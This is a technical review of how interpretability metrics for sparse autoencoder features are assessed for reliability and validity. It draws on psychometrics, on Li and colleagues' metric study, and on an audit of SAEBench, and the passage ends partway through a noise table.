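# Reliability and construct validity of interpretability metrics

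## What interpretability metrics score, and what reliability and validity mean

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. It typically produces short explanations of individual parts, for example that one part stands for legal terms and another for words that begin with W. A large network has too many parts for people to check these explanations by hand, so researchers score them automatically. An interpretability metric is a procedure that takes an explanation, or the part it explains, and returns a number. Most metrics are meant to measure either readability, which is how easily a person can understand what the part stands for, or faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects what the network computes.

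Researchers disagree about when to trust interpretability metrics. Some want proof that a metric gives the same score twice before anyone asks what it measures. Others test metrics on cases where the right answer is known, or check whether high-scoring explanations are useful for anything.

### One feature and two questions

Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, describe a direction inside Pythia-70M, a small language model, that responds to points of the compass. The tokens (words or pieces of words) that activate it most include *north*, *west*, *east*, *southern* and, oddly, *dorsal*. When the researchers set the model's internal state so that only this direction was highly active, the tokens that became most likely included *western*, *ward*, *bound* and *ampton*, as in westward, northbound and Southampton.

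Researchers call such a direction a feature. The term covers any neuron, or direction in a model's internal activations, that they take to stand for one concept. (Some papers say "concept" or "latent" instead.) A person can plainly tell what this one stands for, but the word lists don't establish whether the model uses it. They show which text activates the feature and what happens when someone forces it on, but the feature might still make little difference to ordinary predictions. Finding out requires interfering with the model. Li and colleagues measure faithfulness by perturbing the internal state, for instance by removing whatever lies along the feature's direction, and recording how much the output changes.

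Other features in the same set are much harder to interpret. One responds to *task*, *carbohydrates*, *radiation* and *musician*, and promotes *answer*, *tumor* and *disambiguation*. Nobody could name it with confidence, but the model may still rely on it.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for keeping such questions separate. They distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people and is close to readability. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations can produce explanations of a model's decisions that sound right but are not guaranteed to describe how the model decided. If a judge relies on such an explanation of a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. Jacovi and Goldberg add that people cannot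 assess faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list layer by layer. In Pythia-70M, the list has 512 entries. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. One hypothesis, superposition, is that the model represents more features than it has neurons, with each feature corresponding to a direction in the 512-dimensional space.

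A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to recover those directions. The version in Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and computes a strength $c_i$ for every feature in a large dictionary:

$$\mathbf{c} = \mathrm{ReLU}(M\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_i c_i \mathbf{f}_i$$

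ReLU turns negative values into zero. The rows of the matrix $M$ are the feature directions $\mathbf{f}_i$, $\mathbf{b}$ is a learned offset, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the attempt to rebuild $\mathbf{x}$ from the active features. Training minimises

$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert \mathbf{c} \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises total feature strength, so that only a few features are active on each token. $\alpha$ sets the balance between them.

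Neither term in the SAE's training objective takes account of human readers or the model's later layers. An SAE can therefore do well on that objective with features that nobody can read or that matter little to the output, so readability and faithfulness need separate checks. The reconstruction also loses information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstructions, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

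People can do both checks by hand for single features. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that fires almost only on apostrophes. When they removed it, the prediction for the token *s* fell the most, as one would expect if the model uses the feature to write possessives and words like "let's". That is good evidence on both questions, but a person had to find the feature, look at the text and interpret the change in output, and a dictionary can hold thousands or millions of features.

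### The autointerpretability pipeline

The usual way to score features in bulk comes from work at OpenAI by Steven Bills and colleagues in 2023. One language model describes the feature and another tries to predict its activity from the description. Cunningham and colleagues ran it like this:

1. They took 64-token fragments from the first 50,000 lines of a web-text collection and recorded the feature's activation on every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
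2. From the 20 fragments with the highest activations they gave five to GPT-4, with the activations marked, and asked it to explain when the feature fires.
3. They gave the explanation to GPT-3.5, along with five other high-activation fragments and five random ones, and had it guess the activation on each token.
4. They computed the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. That correlation is the autointerpretability score. A perfect match gives 1, and guesses unrelated to the truth give about 0.

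Among the first five features in one dictionary, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19 and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. A tidy description, the letter W and words that begin with it, scored 0.55, slightly below the 0.57 for a messy one, the number 5 with weaker activity on personal names and some nouns. The score measures how well a description predicts activations, whether or not it names a single clear idea, so it is related to readability but not quite the same.

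The choice of test fragments also affects the score. Most features are inactive on most text, so ten random fragments would often contain no activity to predict, which is why the recipe adds fragments that strongly activate the feature. As a result, a description can be too broad and still score well. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, cite a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that covers every use of "stop" scores highly, because it covers all the real cases and the test fragments rarely include other uses of the word.

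Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, responded with scores that depend on telling activating text from non-activating text. Two of these scores are detection, in which a language model judges whether a whole passage would activate the feature, and fuzzing, in which it judges whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that would activate it. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested the pipeline with both scores and the original one, now called simulation. They added a fourth score, purity, for whether strong activations occur only where the concept does.

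The pipeline in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is even stricter. Two models each write descriptions and test the other's on articles not used to write them. Some of the negative examples are passages where a similar feature fires but the tested feature does not, so a description like "stop" should fail on them.

All of these scores are based on the text that activates a feature, and none tests how removing the feature changes the output. Li and colleagues therefore classify the language-model score as a readability metric. A high score does not establish faithfulness.

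### Reliability

Reliability is the degree to which differences in scores reflect stable differences between the things scored rather than random error. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to measures of social bias in language models and illustrates it with the example of measuring height. A long ruler fixed to a wall gives more precise readings than a tape measure held up by hand.

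Li and colleagues check three forms of reliability. Test-retest reliability is agreement between two runs of the same metric on the same features. The autointerpretability pipeline can have low test-retest reliability because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a second run may produce a different description or different guesses. Subset consistency is agreement between scores from different portions of the data. If the compass feature scores higher than the apostrophe feature on one batch of text and lower on the next, either the metric has a problem or the batches are too small. Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which human raters agree about the same features. Each check produces a coefficient, usually a correlation or a similar statistic.

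A metric can easily get high reliability for bad reasons. Van der Wal and colleagues point out that a test made up of copies of one item would be perfectly consistent. Or suppose a metric scores each feature by the number of letters in its label, so that "Compass directions" gets 17. This metric would have perfect reliability in all three forms. Counting again tomorrow would give the same score, and so would using any subset of the data, because the count doesn't depend on the text that ran through the model. Any two people who can count would also agree on the score.

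Relabeling the feature "points of the compass" raises its score to 18, although the feature is no easier to understand and the model has not changed. The feature that mixes carbohydrates and musicians, labeled "assorted unrelated nouns", scores highest at 22. Perhaps label length does track something, since vague features may need longer labels, but that is a guess about what the number measures, and recounting the letters would not test it. The score is also repeatable only while the label stays fixed. If a language model wrote a new label on every run, the letter count would vary too. Reliability is a property of the whole procedure, including the steps before the final calculation.

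### Validity

The letter count lacks validity, the extent to which a metric measures the property that people say it measures. Psychologists call that property a construct when nobody can observe it directly. Intelligence is the standard example, and readability and faithfulness are also constructs.

Much of the vocabulary goes back to Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They begin with the simple case, in which the tester has an accepted reference, or criterion, and correlates the test with it. If the criterion is measured at about the same time as the test, the correlation shows concurrent validity. Their example is a multiple-choice spelling test used as a substitute for dictation. If the criterion is measured later, the correlation shows predictive validity. Later writers group the two as criterion validity. For interpretability metrics, comparing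 scores with people's ratings of the same features would test concurrent validity. Checking whether today's scores predict which features engineers can later use to steer a model would test predictive validity.

Often no criterion is good enough to validate a test against, and Cronbach and Meehl use the term construct validity for these cases. Suppose a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to show that the test predicts sweating, but the claim that it measures proneness to anxiety needs much more evidence, because the test might be measuring academic ambition instead. The investigator therefore also checks whether the test agrees with friends' ratings of tenseness, and whether it is unrelated to social class and career aims, as it should be if ambition isn't the explanation.

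Convergent validity means that metrics of the same construct agree. For example, two faithfulness metrics, one that deletes a feature and one that changes it slightly, should rank features in a similar order. Discriminant validity means that metrics of different constructs do not agree closely, so a readability metric should not correlate strongly with a faithfulness metric. Li and colleagues examine both kinds of validity in a multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations among metrics of several constructs.

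Readability is a fact about human readers, so their ratings are at least a natural criterion for readability metrics. If Jacovi and Goldberg are right about human judgement, faithfulness has no such criterion, and its metrics have to rely on indirect evidence. Even a natural criterion may be provisional. Cronbach and Meehl recall that people first accepted the thermometer because it roughly matched what felt hot to the touch, and later trusted it over touch.

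Papers on metrics use these terms loosely. Li and colleagues define concurrent validity as how far a score "predicts" a validated measure, and they write that their metrics predict human ratings, although no later outcome is involved. They also call discriminant validity "divergent". Van der Wal and colleagues mention a study that treated agreement between different bias measures as inter-rater reliability, but they would call it convergent validity. It is safer to check which measures a study correlated, and when it took them, than to rely on the label.

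### Stable scores and stable features

"Stability" has two meanings in this literature. One is metric stability, which is whether a metric gives the same feature the same score when the measurement is repeated. Van der Ben and colleagues study this by keeping the SAE's features fixed and varying the text collection, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the description, and the wording.

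Feature stability is how consistently an autoencoder learns the same features when retrained from a different random start. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report that for standard SAEs the overlap between two such runs can be as low as 30%. They argue that better designs largely fix this. They reach about 0.80 with TopK SAEs, which keep only a set number of the strongest features active on each token. This score is the average similarity of the best-matched pairs of features, where 1 means that the two dictionaries match perfectly, so it is not directly comparable to the 30% overlap. In a fairer comparison on artificial data, where they knew the true features, TopK SAEs recovered those features with a score of 0.97, against 0.63 for the standard design.

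Either kind of stability can occur without the other. The letter count gives a steady score even to a feature that disappears on the next training run, and autointerpretability scores can be erratic for a feature that appears in every run. The dispute over what makes a metric trustworthy is about metric stability. Including retraining would confuse the issue because scores that change from one trained model to the next may mean either that the measure is unreliable or that the models really differ, as van der Wal and colleagues note of bias measures. Holding the features fixed rules out the second explanation.

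## The case for testing reliability first and validity second

Psychologists who build a test usually check that its scores are consistent before they argue about what it measures. Li and colleagues followed the same order with interpretability metrics in a study presented in November 2024 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. Because "being reliable is a premise of being valid," as they write, they first estimated the reliability of each metric and removed the ones that fell short. They then asked whether the rest measured readability or faithfulness.

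Testing reliability first is also practical. In an earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Concept-based Explanations of Language Models* (2024), Li, Jin and colleagues note that extracted features may have no correct labels to check against, and that the range of possible feature sets is nearly endless. Reliability can be tested without correct labels, because the test only compares a metric's scores with one another.

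### Measurement theory for machine-written text

Li and colleagues adapted their method from *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which is about metrics for machine-written text. Researchers in that field face a similar difficulty, because a news article has no single correct summary. Some of their metrics count the word sequences that a summary shares with a human-written one. Others use a neural network to compare meanings, or ask a language model for a rating. Researchers then have to decide whether a system that scores 0.42 is really better than one that scores 0.39.

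Xiao and colleagues start from classical test theory, the standard psychological model of measurement error. It splits an observed score $X$ into a true score $T$ and a random error $E$ that averages out to zero over many repetitions. Reliability, written here as $\rho_X$, is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores:

$$X = T + E, \qquad \rho_X = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_X^2} = 1 - \frac{\sigma_E^2}{\sigma_X^2}$$

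The word "true" can mislead, because in this calculation $T$ is whatever part of the score stays the same on repetition, including any constant bias. The letter count is therefore all true score and no error.

A metric's reliability also depends on which features someone scores. Suppose its random error has a variance of 0.01. Across a varied set of features whose true scores have a variance of 0.04, its reliability is 0.04/0.05, or 0.80. Across a set of similar features whose true scores have a variance of only 0.01, its reliability is 0.01/0.02, or 0.50.

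We can't observe $T$ and $E$ separately, but we can estimate reliability by scoring every feature twice. The two scores for one feature are $T + E_1$ and $T + E_2$. If the errors are independent, the scores covary only through $T$, so their covariance is $\sigma_T^2$. If the noise is also equally large in both runs, each set of scores has variance $\sigma_X^2$. The correlation between the runs therefore estimates $\sigma_T^2/\sigma_X^2$, which is the reliability. This assumes that true scores don't change between runs. That can fail with people, who may remember the test, but it is a safe assumption for a network whose weights stay fixed.

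Xiao and colleagues tested the reliability of 16 metrics on 1,700 summaries, which 17 systems wrote for the same 100 news articles. They ran every metric twice, averaged the scores for each system, and correlated the two sets of averages. Most metrics were very stable. The less stable ones relied on language models, in particular G-Eval, which uses GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to rate summaries. Some of these had correlations below 0.9, the conventional threshold for good reliability, though the GPT-4 versions were more stable than the GPT-3.5 versions.

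They also checked whether scores were consistent across articles. ROUGE, a family of metrics that count shared word sequences, became less consistent as the sequences got longer. This is unsurprising because two summaries rarely share four words in a row, so a few chance matches can move the score.

A reliability coefficient also gives a margin of error, $\sigma_E = \sigma_X\sqrt{1-\rho_X}$. For METEOR, another automatic metric, the scores of the 17 systems had a standard deviation of 0.38 and a reliability of 0.966, so the error is about 0.07. Xiao and colleagues therefore consider a gap of less than 0.07 between two systems of limited interest.

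To reduce noise, they advise averaging several runs of a metric that depends on a language model, and using more articles for a metric like ROUGE-4. They kept the noisy metrics and compared every automatic metric with ratings by three experts. This comparison revealed problems that more runs would not fix. The GPT-4 prompt for rating coherence correlated 0.65 with the experts' coherence scores but 0.75 with their fluency scores. A single expert's ratings of coherence and relevance correlated at 0.65 to 0.71, almost as closely as different experts' ratings of coherence alone (0.69 to 0.81), so the experts may have been rating much the same quality under two names.

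Removing metrics that fail the reliability check is a step that Li and colleagues added.

### The models and the faithfulness metrics

Li and colleagues worked mainly on the third of six layers in Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters. They repeated the analysis on two other layers of that model and on one layer of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers and 124 million parameters. Both models were small even in 2024, and the researchers attribute the choice to limited computing power and money. They drew 100 neurons and 100 SAE features at random from the main layer. They treated each one as a function that takes an activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ and returns a strength, so the same metrics apply to both.

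A faithfulness metric in this study has two parts, a way of disturbing the feature and a way of measuring how much the output changes. One way of disturbing it is ablation, which removes the feature from the activation vector. The difficulty is deciding how much to remove. A push of fixed size might erase one feature completely and barely touch another, and the comparison between them would be unfair. Li and colleagues therefore look for the closest vector $\mathbf{h}'$ at which the feature's strength is exactly zero. For a feature with direction $\mathbf{v}$ and strength $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}$, the answer is

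$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \frac{\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}}{\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{v}}\,\mathbf{v}$$

In a model with only two activations, $\mathbf{h} = (3, 1)$, a feature with direction $\mathbf{v} = (1, 1)$ has strength $3 + 1 = 4$. Since $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{v} = 2$, ablation subtracts $\frac{4}{2}(1,1) = (2,2)$ and leaves $\mathbf{h}' = (1, -1)$, whose strength is $1 - 1 = 0$. Setting both activations to zero would also bring the strength to zero, but it would remove the $(1,-1)$ part, which has nothing to do with this feature. Ablation keeps that part because moving at right angles to $\mathbf{v}$ doesn't change the strength, so the smallest change that brings the strength to zero is along $\mathbf{v}$.

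The calculation changes slightly for SAE features because their strength is $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b)$, where $b$ is a learned offset. If $b = -2$ in the same example, the strength is 2, so ablation subtracts only $(1,1)$ and leaves $(2, 0)$. Ablating an inactive feature changes nothing.

The other way to disturb a feature is to increase it very slightly. The activation vector moves a tiny distance along $\mathbf{v}$, for instance from $(3, 1)$ to about $(3.007, 1.007)$, and the metric is the output's rate of change at the current point, which is a gradient. This can give a different result from ablation, because a model may hardly respond to a slight increase in a feature that is already strong and still depend on the feature being there.

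After either disturbance, Li and colleagues measure the change in output in up to four ways:

| Change in output | After ablation | After a slight increase |
|---|---|---|
| Loss (how badly the model predicts the actual next token) | ABL-Loss | GRAD-Loss |
| Whole distribution over possible next tokens | ABL-Div | omitted |
| Score of the token the model favoured | ABL-PClass | GRAD-PClass |
| Score of the token that actually came next | ABL-TClass | GRAD-TClass |

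For the whole distribution, Li and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They leave out its gradient version because gradients work on one output at a time and the vocabulary is large. For all seven metrics, they average the change over many tokens, giving more weight to those on which the feature is strongly active.

### The readability metrics

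Li and colleagues approximate readability using an idea from topic modelling, in which programs sort large text collections into themes and researchers need to know whether a theme makes sense. If the words associated with a feature resemble one another, a person can probably tell what the feature stands for.

On the input side, they find the tokens that activate the feature most strongly. They also delete the surrounding words one at a time to find the context that most affects the activation. They keep the ten strongest tokens. On the output side, they use the tokens that the feature promotes when they force it on, as in the compass example. This gives one list of words for each side, and the metric is the similarity between the words on a list, which they compute in four ways.

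Two of these rely on how often words occur together. For words $x$ and $y$, with a small constant $\epsilon$ that prevents the logarithm of zero,

$$\text{UCI} = \log\frac{P(x,y)+\epsilon}{P(x)\,P(y)}, \qquad \text{UMass} = \log\frac{P(x,y)+\epsilon}{P(y)}$$

UCI compares how often two words appear together with how often they would by chance. Suppose that *north* and *south* each occur in one passage out of 100. If the words were unrelated, they would appear together in one passage out of 10,000. If writers mostly mention one direction at a time, *north* and *south* may appear together no more often than that, and their UCI would be near zero, as it would for unrelated words such as *north* and *carbohydrates*.

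The other two measures use embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent tokens. EmbDist is based on the distance between two embeddings, and EmbCos on the angle between them (cosine similarity). Both can treat *north* and *south* as similar even if the words never appear side by side. Li and colleagues take the embeddings from Pythia-70M, the model under study, so these scores partly reflect how that model groups words, which may differ from how readers group them.

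They apply the co-occurrence measures only to input words, because a word the feature promotes in the output may not occur in the text sample. That leaves six similarity metrics: IN-UCI, IN-UMass, IN-EmbDist, IN-EmbCos, OUT-EmbDist and OUT-EmbCos.

The seventh readability metric, LLM-Score, is the autointerpretability score, in which a version of GPT-4 guesses a feature's activations. It cost about a dollar per feature. Li and colleagues object that the language model is given too little text. By their count, earlier work of this kind used fewer than 100 samples per feature, while their similarity metrics use more than 2,000. One of their features responds to many parts of LaTeX, a typesetting language. GPT-4 was given only a few examples, described the feature as mathematical symbols and markup, and then guessed its activations on other text incorrectly.

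### Two coefficients and a bar of 0.9

Each metric had to pass two numerical checks. Li and colleagues measured test-retest reliability with the Pearson correlation between two runs. They checked subset consistency by comparing scores from ten batches of text, each with 256 sequences of 128 tokens.

The coefficient for subset consistency is Cronbach's alpha. With $J$ batches, where $X_j$ is a feature's score on batch $j$ and $X_{\text{all}}$ is the sum over all the batches,

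$$\alpha = \frac{J}{J-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sigma_{X_j}^2}{\sigma_{X_{\text{all}}}^2}\right)$$

The variances are calculated across features. If the same features score high across batches, adding the batches together increases the differences between features, and the total varies much more than the separate batches do. If different features score high in different batches, the differences partly cancel.

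Suppose three features score 1, 2 and 3 on one batch and 2, 3 and 4 on another. Each batch has a variance of 1. The totals are 3, 5 and 7, with a variance of 4, so $\alpha = 2(1 - \frac{2}{4}) = 1$. The second batch's uniformly higher scores don't lower alpha. If the last two features swap scores on the second batch, giving 2, 4 and 3, the totals are 3, 6 and 6, with a variance of 3, and alpha drops to 0.67.

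Alpha is a lower bound on reliability, so a metric's actual reliability may be higher. Alpha also tends to rise with the number of parts, even when the parts are no more alike. In *A standard for test reliability in group research*, Ellis (2012) describes a questionnaire in which half the questions measure one thing and half measure something unrelated. Its alpha is 0.35 with four questions and 0.80 with 20 questions of the same two kinds.

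The same arithmetic applies to batches of text. If the scores from ten batches have equal variances, alpha reaches 0.9 when the average correlation between pairs of batches is about 0.47. Passing the test is therefore evidence that scores based on all 327,680 tokens are reliable, but scores from a single batch could be much noisier.

Li and colleagues set the threshold at 0.9 for both coefficients, a figure they take from a psychometrics textbook by Nunnally and Bernstein. Ellis notes, however, that Nunnally thought it often wasteful to go much beyond 0.80 in basic research.

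### The four metrics that failed

LLM-Score was the only metric to fail the test-retest check. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model's random word choice may be the cause. The other metrics passed easily because they involve no random step and return the same score on every run with the same data. Subset consistency was a harder test for them, and three failed it.

GRAD-Loss was one of the metrics that failed. Li and colleagues attribute its inconsistency to "the coupling of gradient and loss during training" but don't explain further. The reason may be that adding the same tiny vector at every token has much the same effect as adjusting the model's parameters, which training has already adjusted until small changes make almost no average difference to the loss. If so, GRAD-Loss would have little stable signal to measure, and its scores would mostly reflect which text happened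 to be in the batch. Training does not minimise the scores of individual tokens, which would explain why GRAD-PClass and GRAD-TClass passed. This is a conjecture that would need to be tested on models at different stages of training.

The other two were the co-occurrence metrics, IN-UCI and IN-UMass. The stated reason is that different features go with very different word sequences. Two uncommon words rarely appear together, so a few passages can change their co-occurrence count, and the passages differ from batch to batch.

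Li and colleagues also criticized how IN-UCI ranked the compass feature. Among the 200 features, it came first by IN-EmbCos and third by LLM-Score, but 172nd by IN-UCI, because a passage often names only one direction. More text would make the counts steadier, but it would only place the compass feature near the bottom more consistently. IN-UCI thus has a validity problem as well as a reliability problem, and a person found the validity problem by looking at a single feature.

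Ten of the 14 metrics passed. Li and colleagues also checked agreement among the people whose ratings they planned to use as a criterion. Three raters scored all 200 features from 1 to 5, once for the input words and once for the output words, without knowing which method had produced each feature. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of feature pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.77 for input words and 0.75 for output words. If no features were tied, 0.77 would mean that two raters agree about the order of almost nine pairs in ten. These values are not on the same scale as the 0.9 threshold, and Li and colleagues simply call them high.

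The reliability results were similar in the other layers and in GPT-2 small. Subset consistency was slightly better in deeper layers, perhaps because the model has discarded more irrelevant information by then.

### Why noise makes a correlation hard to read

Li and colleagues then compared the remaining metrics with the human ratings and with one another. Both comparisons use correlations, which random error lowers in a predictable way. This effect is called attenuation, and Charles Spearman showed how to correct for it in 1904, as Traub recounts in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*.

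Let $X$ be a readability metric and $Y$ the average human rating, each made up of a true score and a random error. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores and to each other, they contribute nothing to the covariance of $X$ and $Y$, which is just the covariance of the true scores. They do enlarge the variances. By the definition of reliability, $\sigma_X^2 = \sigma_{T_X}^2/\rho_X$, and the same holds for $Y$. A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so

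$$r_{XY} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(T_X, T_Y)}{\sigma_X\,\sigma_Y} = r_{T_X T_Y}\,\sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y}$$

The observed correlation between two measures equals their true correlation times the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Since no true correlation exceeds 1, that square root is the highest correlation anyone can expect to observe.

If the metric has a reliability of 0.49 and the human ratings have a reliability of 0.81, the ceiling on their observed correlation is $\sqrt{0.49 \times 0.81} = 0.63$. A metric whose true scores correlate with the true ratings at 0.9 would be an excellent measure of readability, but its observed correlation would be about 0.57. A researcher who sees 0.57 and doesn't know the reliabilities cannot tell this metric from a perfectly reliable one that is only moderately related to readability.

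Noise can even reverse a comparison between metrics. A second metric with a reliability of 0.95 but a true correlation of only 0.7 with the same ratings would have an observed correlation of about 0.61, which would make it look better than the first. Anyone who chose between the two by their observed agreement with people would pick the one that tracks readability less closely.

The best argument for testing reliability first is that a low correlation with human ratings is ambiguous until somebody has measured the noise. A high correlation supports a metric's validity even if the metric is noisy, because random error would normally have lowered it. Requiring a reliability of at least 0.9 reduces the ambiguity of a low correlation. When the metric and the human ratings both have a reliability of 0.9, the maximum observable correlation is also 0.9, so the observed correlation is only 10% lower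 than the true one.

Scoring more features doesn't help. It makes the estimate of the observed correlation more precise, but that correlation is the attenuated one. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* makes the same point about observations in general, that no increase in their number can lessen the gap. What helps is measuring each feature more than once. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Ellis uses to work out the best length for a test, gives the reliability of an average over $k$ runs:

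$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

A metric with a reliability of 0.49 would reach about 0.83 if its scores were averaged over five runs, and 0.91 over ten. At the price Li and colleagues paid for LLM-Score, ten runs on 200 features would cost about $2,000.

Attenuation also occurs in real data. In *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks*, researchers took pairs of psychological tasks with enough data for high reliability and discarded some of the data to lower the reliability, repeating this 1,000 times for each level of reliability. The average correlation between two tasks fell below its true value as reliability dropped, although the people and tasks stayed the same.

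### What the formula requires

A researcher who knows the reliabilities can also reverse the formula, dividing the observed 0.57 by 0.63 to recover the true correlation of 0.9. Ellis points out that this works even for low reliabilities, as long as the researcher has estimated them accurately. Alpha is a risky estimate to use because it is a lower bound, so dividing by it can overstate the true correlation. Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, says the correction shows whether a correlation is low because of measurement error or because the two measures are unrelated, but is no substitute for precise measurement. The correction doesn't improve the metric itself, so someone who needs to pick the 50 most readable features from a dictionary still has to work with the noisy scores.

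The formula also requires independent errors. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* covers other cases, including some in which error makes a correlation larger. Computing interpretability metrics on the same text could have this effect. If a batch contains unusually many legal documents, two metrics computed on it may both rate a legal feature too highly and so seem to agree more than they should. Human ratings of the same words could share some of that error.

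Finally, the attenuation formula holds for Pearson correlations but not for Kendall's tau, which depends only on the order of the scores. Noise usually lowers tau too, but by a different amount. If the scores in the earlier example follow normal distributions, a true Pearson correlation of 0.9 corresponds to a tau of about 0.71. Noise that reduces the Pearson correlation to 0.57 reduces tau to about 0.38, whereas multiplying 0.71 by the ceiling of 0.63 would give 0.45. Li and colleagues use tau for agreement between raters and between metrics, so the formula can't show how much of a low value is due to noise. They also report Pearson correlations for the comparison with human ratings.

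For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 language models a questionnaire about their own habits, such as refusing requests or adding disclaimers, and compared their answers with people's ratings of their actual replies. The reliability of the ratings ranged from 0.31 to 0.62 across the five traits, which by his calculation capped the observable correlations at 0.55 to 0.78. The average correlation was 0.09, far below any of these caps. Without the reliabilities, someone could have blamed noisy ratings for so weak a result.

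Verbosity was the exception, with a correlation of 0.40 that rose to 0.71 after correcting for noise in both measures. The uncorrected figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 25 models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. The questionnaire was consistent, with an alpha of at least 0.93 for every trait. All five scales would therefore have met a threshold of 0.9, including the four whose scores were almost uncorrelated with people's ratings of the models' behaviour.

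## The case for testing metrics against known answers

A correlation between two sets of scores shows how closely they vary together, but not what either measures. The number of letters in feature labels would correlate strongly with the number of words, but neither would measure readability well. Some researchers therefore want to test metrics on cases where they know the right answer, much as people check a kitchen scale with a one-kilogram weight.

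Nobody has a list of the features that a real language model uses, so researchers have to create test cases with known answers. They can generate artificial activations from features they chose, damage an autoencoder, or edit a model so that they know why it gives a certain answer. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used artificial activations and damaged autoencoders to audit SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders.

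### What SAEBench measures

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) built *SAEBench* because many new autoencoder designs were appearing, and their inventors mostly judged them by how well they reconstructed activations. SAEBench puts eight evaluations into one package, and the team published scores for more than 200 autoencoders. Chanin worked on both SAEBench and the audit of it.

Li and colleagues studied metrics that score single features. SAEBench metrics each give one score to a whole dictionary, and researchers use them to decide which of two autoencoders is better. Chanin audited six of these metrics.

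Sparse probing tests whether a concept is concentrated in a few features. It starts with labeled texts, such as short biographies labeled by profession. It then finds the $k$ features that best separate two labels and trains a simple classifier on those features alone. The score is the classifier's accuracy on new texts. The standard version uses five datasets, while a newer one, sae-probes, uses 113 and tunes the classifier more carefully.

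Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. Suppose it learns to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. It will rely partly on gender and make mistakes on a balanced set of biographies. The evaluation then removes the $N$ features most associated with gender. If the autoencoder has separated gender from profession, the classifier should improve. With $A$ for accuracy on the balanced set,

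$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after removal}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{unbiased}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

where $A_{\text{unbiased}}$ comes from a classifier that learned from unbiased data. If removal raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.75 and an unbiased classifier would reach 0.90, the score is 0.5.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) does not need biased data. It trains one classifier for each of several professions, then removes the $N$ features that matter most to one classifier. The score is the drop in that classifier's accuracy minus the average drop in the others', so an autoencoder scores well if removing features disables the "nurse" classifier without affecting the "surgeon" classifier. SCR and TPP both use $N = 10$ by default, written "top-10".

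RAVEL tests edits to the model's own behaviour. A typical edit replaces some of the feature strengths on the word *Paris* with those on *Tokyo*. The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken in Paris. The disentanglement score averages success at changing the first fact and at preserving the second. The sixth metric is an autointerpretability score similar to detection, averaged over 1,000 randomly chosen features.

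### Five runs on the same autoencoder

Chanin first measured noise by running each evaluation five times on the same public autoencoder, with different random seeds. The autoencoder has about 65,000 features and was trained on layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B model.

| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
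| sae-probes, $k=5$ | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Autointerpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, $k=1$ | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, top-10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, top-500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, top-50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, top-500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

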